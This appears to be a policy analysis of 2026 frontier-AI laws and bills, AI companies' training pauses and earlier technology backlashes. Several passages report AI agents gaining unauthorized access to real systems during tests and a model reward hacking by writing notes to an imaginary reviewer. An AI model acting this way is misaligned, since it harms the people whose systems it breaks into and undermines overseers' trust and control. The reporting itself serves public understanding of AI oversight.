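The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The law also sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

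Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to make the three state laws a national standard. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes their main contributions as rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. The auditing rules can't have come from SB 53, which lost its audit requirement. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an audit requirement doesn't by itself let anyone stop a training run.

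California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for approving organizations that assess AI risks. State officials have until 2028 to write the approval criteria. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) specifies that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. A company that chooses to be audited can cite the audit in its defense if somebody sues over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

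The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2026 was about $1.4 billion, nearly as much as its copyright settlement.

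The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw the model. That could delay a release, but it would not stop training elsewhere. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that writes training code, but a regulator could reply that building the next product is essential to providing it.

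### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, which would let the federal government halt frontier work. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, and its duties increase with a developer's size. The strictest apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

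| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (text of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training or operating a model | No filing or approval | Large developers must file a disclosure statement |
| Reports on risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
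| When loss of control counts as an incident | If it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Independent checks | None | Annual audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to suspend training or internal use | None | Emergency orders |

Large developers could not train or run a frontier model without the disclosure statement, so it resembles a license. But it would list only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill states no grounds on which officials could refuse it.

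The ongoing assessments would be more demanding. An independent organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, would get access to a company's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk enough, including the risk from internal use. The bill treats mitigation as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expected its model to cure diseases could justify a high risk. If the assessor recommends changes, the company must describe what it intends to do, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill doesn't directly require the company to make the recommended changes, though later regulations could make some of them compulsory.

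Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on research computing in the first half of 2026, so executives might worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for willful violations.

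The Secretary could limit an order to "particular purposes or uses", for example by forbidding a company to use a model to build its successor while letting researchers keep using it for alignment work. By default, an order would also cover any later model trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, which would stop a company from evading the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one. This default could also block some alignment research, such as the trial in which Sonnet 5 built training data for Opus 4.8, unless the Secretary made an exception.

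A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, slightly longer than one doubling of time horizons in the earlier illustration. Together they would lengthen the alignment window by that much only if no other developer took the lead in the meantime. Orders against only the leading company would delay the frontier by about two months if its nearest rival was two months behind.

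The bill's other provisions might take effect too late. If Congress passed it in July 2027, developers would not have to publish their frameworks until July 2028, when the window in the illustration closes. The Commerce Department would have until January 2028 to write the rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until up to a year after the department licensed the first one. The emergency powers have no waiting period and could matter sooner, but they would depend on a Secretary who answers to the President. Section 8 would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

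### Bans on superintelligence and research automation

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would restrict AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

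The pause could lengthen the alignment window more than any other proposal before Congress. If the agency took 18 months to set up its rules, a 24-month window would last 42 months, assuming researchers could keep using existing models and developers in other countries didn't take the lead.

The ban might take those models away. The summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, can easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that models already met the first criterion in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the criteria. If that ability alone were enough, the ban would cover the Anthropic models that METR credited with most of the company's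 acceleration. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so alignment researchers could lose their best tools.

Other proposals concern research automation more directly. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts federal safeguards in place, and would make it a crime for employees to disable technical safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has published a framework that would ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. As of late November 2026, neither proposal had been introduced as a bill in Congress.

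Trahan has proposed a milder approach. In November, she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. According to Crowell & Moring, a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to report "unsafe" recursive self-improvement as a safety incident.

The effect of all these proposals depends on their definition of recursive self-improvement. By Anthropic's count, people still took part in all of its AI research and development in August 2026, so a ban on research with no human involvement would have changed nothing there that month. A ban on any model that could speed up AI research would probably have covered most frontier models, including those that alignment researchers use.

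Audits alone would not slow research automation much, but they could give officials some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment. That evidence would make it easier for officials to justify an emergency order.

### What prompted these laws and bills

SB 53 and the RAISE Act came before both the security incidents of summer 2026 and the midterms. California's legislators explained their reasons in the text of SB 53, citing a working group of experts that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. They mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not chatbots, deepfakes or jobs.

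Federal work on the FRONTIER Act also began before the incidents. Trahan and Obernolte released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Trahan said in a statement that AI threatened national security, safety and workers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks.

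According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Trahan and Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act the next day. The bill is more than 70 pages long and based on a draft from June, so it must have been mostly finished by then. The attack may have won the bill some support, but the capabilities of new models and what experts said about them did more to shape it.

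The Sanders-Casar bill is better evidence that an accident can redirect anger toward frontier development. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites cases of AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaping control and hacking other companies. It also quotes the three companies' earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Some people had hoped that companies' promises, even insincere ones, would become binding in this way.

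Sanders was already worried about catastrophe, though. In March, he had proposed halting data center construction until Congress passed safeguards against AI's dangers. The first finding in the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophic consequences. Sanders had therefore tied a concern about frontier AI to data centers, which many voters disliked. After the incidents, he proposed stopping development itself.

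There are a few signs that regulating AI products leads politicians to regulate frontier developers. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and California's bill on using AI to fire workers. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney said that week's news showed AI posed "real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But he also said the law carried out a recommendation of the governor's expert panel, and the law is voluntary.

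Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots, and he and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed letting people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems. But Hawley's interest in frontier AI came before the GUARD Act. A month earlier, in September 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced models. The clearest link between local anger and frontier policy is the campaign of William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan, who focused on opposing a data center and also called for a pause in AI development.

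Sponsors' statements are imperfect evidence of their motives, because they can cite an expert report or a recent accident to justify almost any bill. But politicians have a strong incentive to mention popular complaints. Apart from Trahan's reference to workers, the sponsors' statements on these measures mostly leave out the complaints about chatbots and hiring software behind product rules. Their main concern was what frontier models could do.

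### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act had not advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

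Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass bills in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would usually need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

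A bill that Trump could accept therefore has the best chance. The FRONTIER Act of July came closest to this, because it had Republican sponsors and would override some state laws, which Trump wanted. But Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

The bans have little chance while Trump is president, unless a worse accident changes his mind or wins over many Republicans. Even before the election, Axios was unsure how much support the Sanders-Casar bill would get. The next president takes office in January 2029, about half a year after the window in the illustration closes. If we use METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, the window would still be open then, and a ban passed early in 2029 could lengthen it.

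Republicans and Democrats have found it easier to agree on other AI bills. Six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity ratepayers from the cost of data centers. The bill fits the expectation that legislators act first on harms people can see. House leaders of both parties also supported restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

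Frontier bills have more supporters than before. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January. But some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take over part of their work. A frontier bill could take longer to pass if several committees claimed it.

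### How the preemption fight changed

States have passed every American frontier law so far, and federal law could preempt, or override, them. Several preemption proposals would have let states keep popular rules on products. The public would then be protected from chatbots while frontier developers escaped state regulation, which seems to be the outcome that people who think the backlash is misdirected would expect.

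In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have blocked both new and existing state laws without putting federal oversight in their place, as Hung (2026) points out. The Senate turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then discussed a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' control over their voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

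In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to counter state AI laws. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered burdensome. He also told advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions for those on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but not for those on frontier safety.

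In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them protect children, fight fraud and make zoning decisions. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The proposal closely matched the trade that the misdirection argument predicts, because states would have kept many of the rules that voters noticed but lost their frontier laws, with no comparable federal rule to replace them.

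The proposals became more favorable to frontier regulation in June. That month, a frontier developer published a plan to turn the state laws into a federal standard and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The developer also wanted a federal center to measure recursive self-improvement. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft similarly combined a federal standard with preemption of state laws, which would have lasted three years. The draft could have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

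| Proposal | What states could still do | Federal frontier rule in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Very little for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Protect children, fight fraud, control zoning | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate many uses of AI, but not model development | National version of state frontier laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Protect minors and regulate how others use AI | Audits, reports and emergency orders |
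| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Also set stricter frontier rules | The same, with more reporting and audits of research automation |

### What Section 9(b) would bar

Section 9(b), the FRONTIER Act's preemption provision, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315. Attorneys general in states that opted in could receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

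The exceptions would let states keep protecting minors, regulating businesses that use AI, and enforcing general laws that don't single out AI developers. A state could require a developer to check the ages of its chatbot's users, but not to let auditors examine how it manages catastrophic risk. In this respect, the bill fits the misdirection argument.

But states would give up disclosure laws with small penalties, and the federal government would gain the power to suspend training and internal use. On paper, this would make the country's frontier regulation much stronger. If the Secretary of Commerce never issued an order and the assessors were weak, though, states would have lost their own laws for little benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report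 violations.

The scope of Section 9(b) is somewhat unclear. For example, the ban on state incident-reporting rules isn't limited to frontier models. It could prevent a state from requiring the developer of an ordinary chatbot to report safety incidents involving adults, even though the federal reporting duty would cover only frontier models. The bill could also weaken some product rules this way.

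Section 9(b) may also leave states more power over frontier work than its sponsors intended. It would bar states from requiring approval before training, but it doesn't mention an outright ban on dangerous internal use like the one in SB 1047. California could argue that such a ban isn't a rule on disclosure, auditing or incident reports. A developer would probably reply that Congress had given such decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, and a court would have to decide.

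### What a federal floor would change

Trahan's November rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This is called floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and California could add audits, lower the threshold for covered models or let a state official stop a training run.

A strict law in California would reach most of the leading American developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, but states have been reluctant to enact strict laws. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill with real prohibitions, and each time the governor vetoed it or had it softened.

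States' option to pass new laws could still be valuable even if they rarely used it. A state can respond to an accident within one legislative session, while Congress might take years to revisit a law it had just passed. Companies that expected California to act might also accept stronger federal rules to make a stricter state law less likely. Section 9(b) would give them less reason to compromise, because states could no longer threaten to impose new audit or disclosure duties.

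But a federal floor also makes the bill harder to pass. Companies and the White House want preemption mainly so that developers can follow one set of rules, and a floor would still let states add stricter ones. Obernolte's reluctance to support the rewrite suggests how much Republican support it could lose.

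## What caused the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own training several times in 2026, although no American law could force them to. The dates of the pauses and the companies' explanations mostly point to causes other than public anger, above all a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Public attention probably had more influence on what the companies disclosed than on their decisions to pause.

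### What the companies halted

Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks in software environments and receives a reward when it scores well. If an environment has flaws, the model may learn to get high scores without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

| Company | What stopped | When | Reason given |
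|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three days of RL on Mythos Preview, which it discarded | February | Reward hacking |
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | More faulty environments than staff could check |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face | Security and monitoring needed work |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Same, plus a need for more evidence of alignment |
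| Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Unauthorized access during tests |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January at the earliest | A higher standard of safety |

OpenAI's summer halts began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also held a larger run until 28 August, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) says was for future versions of GPT-6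 Astra, its new flagship model. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released Astra.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents. It paused some cybersecurity tests and the higher-risk RL environments, and had resumed most RL by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

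OpenAI's September halt was shorter but broader. After a research model gained unintended, limited internet access, OpenAI stopped both RL on its frontier models and internal use of them. It had teams of agents test its defenses, fixed the flaws they found and resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, and said it had also barred internet access.

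Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a release doesn't by itself increase the time available for alignment work.

### What the companies said about their reasons

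OpenAI attributed its summer halt to the Hugging Face attack, early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and rapid progress in its internal research. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company had always planned to act if "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention consumer complaints, polls or pending product rules in the three posts they published about their halts.

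*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted the November delay so it had time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to Anthropic, no incident prompted the delay.

Companies have some reason to leave public pressure out of such explanations, since they would rather appear cautious than pressured, so the dates are better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. NBC's poll the following month found that far more voters viewed AI negatively than positively. General hostility evidently didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its promise, and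 five months later a few incidents led both companies to halt training within weeks. Opposition to local data centers was also rising that summer, so the dates don't rule out some influence from public anger.

Anthropic's interruptions in February and April came before any of these incidents were public. The company discarded three days of training because Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic interrupted both training and product work for technical reasons, so consumer anger isn't needed to explain these interruptions.

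### Pressure from staff, officials and investors

Employees probably influenced the pauses more than the public did. In a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, staff of AI companies asked governments and companies to coordinate more on the pace of development, rather than asking their own employers to stop alone. Many Anthropic employees signed it, including some senior leaders.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Days later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he agreed with much of Coxon's diagnosis. But as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down by itself. Of the three steps he proposed, he promised only the first, which was to let independent evaluators work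 inside the company. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then a deal with authoritarian governments, depended on other companies and governments.

Amodei said he changed his position because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier development and said it had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. People inside the laboratories had worried about such catastrophic risks long before most voters had an opinion about AI. Public hostility may have made employees more willing to speak, but neither company has offered evidence of that.

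Officials seem to have had less influence on the halts. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticized Anthropic for failing to detect its incidents for months. The letter cites the company's 31 August post, so they must have sent it after Anthropic had resumed most of its training, although they had questioned the company earlier. Both companies knew that Congress was considering bills on frontier AI, and a voluntary pause is a sensible way to argue that a mandatory one is unnecessary.

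Anthropic's share offering, which raised $81 billion on 19 November, gave it reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Investors generally want new models quickly, but a serious incident just before the offering could have hurt the company far more than losing a few weeks of training. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical essay from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the pre-training delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure on 30 November.

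That earlier disclosure also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before the midterms, so the results did not cause it, though the company might have anticipated them. According to the essay, outsiders can't check that the delay is real because none of them saw the original schedule, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a fairly good reason to believe that some part of the schedule moved.

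### How much time the pauses added

OpenAI's two broad halts total 25 days, but its largest planned run may have been paused for longer. If the hold on that run began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, the hold lasted 39 days, and the September halt would bring the run's total to 50. Anthropic's pre-training delay is at least 42 days.

If the two companies were equally advanced, these halts delayed their next models by 50 and 42 days, and no competitor overtook them, the frontier would be delayed by the shorter time, 42 days. The 24-month window in the earlier illustration would then grow by about six weeks. That is short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down would provide, or the many years that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks are necessary to make the risk very small.

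The real delay was probably less than six weeks, because a company works on several stages of training at once. Suppose it spends four months pre-training a model and two months on RL. If it stops RL for two weeks but continues pre-training the next model, the current model will be two weeks late. The next one can still be on time if the RL team finishes the current model before the next is ready for RL. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research during its August hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, after deciding to delay pre-training.

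Repairing the environments could also make later training more productive, which may make up for some of the lost time. A model that trains on broken tasks learns to cheat as well as to do the work.

The safeguards OpenAI added could slow it for longer than the halts did. It estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. If this applied to all of its research computing, OpenAI could do about 17% less research with the same chips. A company whose computing power triples every year would need about two months to make up that loss:

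ln(1.2) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.17 years, or 61 days

That is an upper limit, since the requirement covers only work in which the most capable models use tools.

Anthropic also announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. The rule restricts internal use but exempts alignment, security and safety research, which is close to what people hoping to lengthen the window want. But the company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a two-week wait delays progress by only about a day and a half. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by six to nine days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

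Alignment researchers could use at least some of the extra time. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first, and Anthropic used its delay to transfer technical staff to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's September halt was probably less useful to alignment researchers because it also covered internal use of the frontier models.

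### Whether the companies would have paused with an indifferent public

OpenAI would probably have halted training in July even if no voter had cared. Its agents had broken into another company, which had detected the intrusion on its own. OpenAI risked a lawsuit, the loss of business customers and another attack by its agents. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to Anthropic's summer halt and to OpenAI's halt in September.

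The November delay is harder to judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates favor companies with responsible practices and competitors copy those practices to attract them. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If nobody outside Anthropic had cared about safety, the company would have had less to gain from an expensive delay. However, his argument relies mostly on machine-learning researchers choosing an employer, who want different things from Anthropic than parents angry about a chatbot do.

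Disclosure depended partly on public attention. KTVU reports that Google revealed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Newspapers investigate such incidents partly because readers are interested, so Google might never have revealed the hacks if the public had been indifferent.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest incident in that first review dated from April, and the company had missed it for about three months. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found another from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

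Public attention may therefore have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's summer halt. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face what its agents had done, Anthropic might not have checked its own records and would have had less reason to pause. The relevant public concern was about AI systems hacking into computers, a worry most Americans shared by October. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that complaints about chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software played a similar role.

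## How earlier backlashes affected the research behind a product

Radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests, genetically modified food and nuclear power all provoked strong public opposition, and governments responded to each. Nuclear weapons research continued, but research on modified crops shrank in Europe. Research on power reactors also shrank, though people still dispute how much the accident at Three Mile Island contributed.

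### Nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty

Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. In the 1950s it fell on pastures, and cows passed it through their milk into children's bones and teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a St. Louis group, asked parents to donate their children's teeth. Its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* attributed about half the strontium-90 in the human diet to milk. The survey eventually found 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. Nobody could see or taste the contamination, so a harm can evidently cause a backlash without being visible if somebody can measure it.

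Fallout was only one reason for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes President Kennedy's wish to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, and the fear of war that followed the Cuban missile crisis. American, British and Soviet negotiators had spent years trying to ban all tests, but failed mainly because they could not agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which dealt with most of the fallout but left underground testing legal.

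The three countries then tested slightly more often than before. The table shows totals of the annual figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* for the ten years on either side of 1963.

| Country | Tests, 1953–1962 | Tests, 1964–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 268 | 389 |
| Soviet Union | 218 | 174 |
| Britain | 22 | 3 |
| Total | 508 | 566 |

Over the whole nuclear age, the three countries conducted 544 tests by the end of 1962, 47 in 1963 and 1,199 afterward.

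The treaty slowed Soviet nuclear testing for a while. According to the table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, 78 of the 79 Soviet tests in 1962 were in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union held no tests in 1963 and nine in 1964, and it did not reach 20 a year until 1971. The United States had less to change because 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 were already underground.

American weapons research also had powerful protectors. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's military leaders, supported the treaty as long as the government adopted safeguards, including "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests and modern laboratories that could attract and keep scientists. They accepted some losses. They did not expect the United States to catch up with the Soviet Union in the most powerful weapons,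 and they expected some effects of nuclear explosions to remain poorly understood.

The government paid for the underground nuclear tests, so no customer could withdraw the funding. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, Gilpatric told the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the money was in the defense and atomic energy budgets. Department of Defense records show that the Joint Chiefs were still insisting on an aggressive underground program in 1977, long after most people had stopped worrying about fallout.

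### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Many European consumers rejected genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s. They saw risks in it and no benefits, according to polling cited in the European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003). The European Union approved no new GM plants for sale from October 1998 until 2004.

The halt restricted sales, but companies could still test unapproved plants outdoors if they notified a national authority. If restricting sales doesn't affect earlier stages of research, these field trials should have continued at about the same rate.

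Notifications of new field trials of genetically modified (GM) plants in Europe fell by 76% in three years, from over 250 in 1998 to 61 in 2001. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) analyzed a register of these notifications kept by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Large companies had submitted 65% of all notifications since 1991. A company needed eight to twelve years of research and development to bring a GM plant to market, and it had little reason to pay for a trial if it doubted that it could ever sell the plant.

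A survey for the Joint Research Centre found the same difference between private and public research. Among companies and institutes working on genetically modified organisms, 39% had canceled research projects in the previous four years. In the private sector 61% had done so, compared with 23% in the public sector. According to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, respondents blamed unclear regulation, an uncertain market and low public acceptance. These reasons are hard to separate, because public hostility contributed to both the unclear regulation and the uncertain market.

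The people who ran the survey expected trials to surge once Europe had new rules on labeling, but Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reported a continuing decline and fears that opponents would destroy GM crops. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* (2012) reported that applications for trials were still falling everywhere except Spain, eight years after approvals resumed. The temporary halt in sales therefore coincided with a much longer decline in research.

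In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops meant only for European growers. A board member said the reason was that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept genetic modification, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*. The company expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe. A year later, BASF (2013) stopped seeking European approval for its genetically modified potatoes.

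But BASF kept some of its research in Europe. Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* lists Ghent and Berlin, along with Raleigh, as the main places where research would continue. The company also had commercial reasons to favor North Carolina. It had run a plant science site there, close to its main markets, since 1998, and a month after announcing the move it said it would invest $33 million in research facilities in the area (BASF, 2012). In 2016, BASF cut back its network of plant research sites in North America as well as in Europe (BASF, 2016), so factors other than public hostility could also shrink this kind of research.

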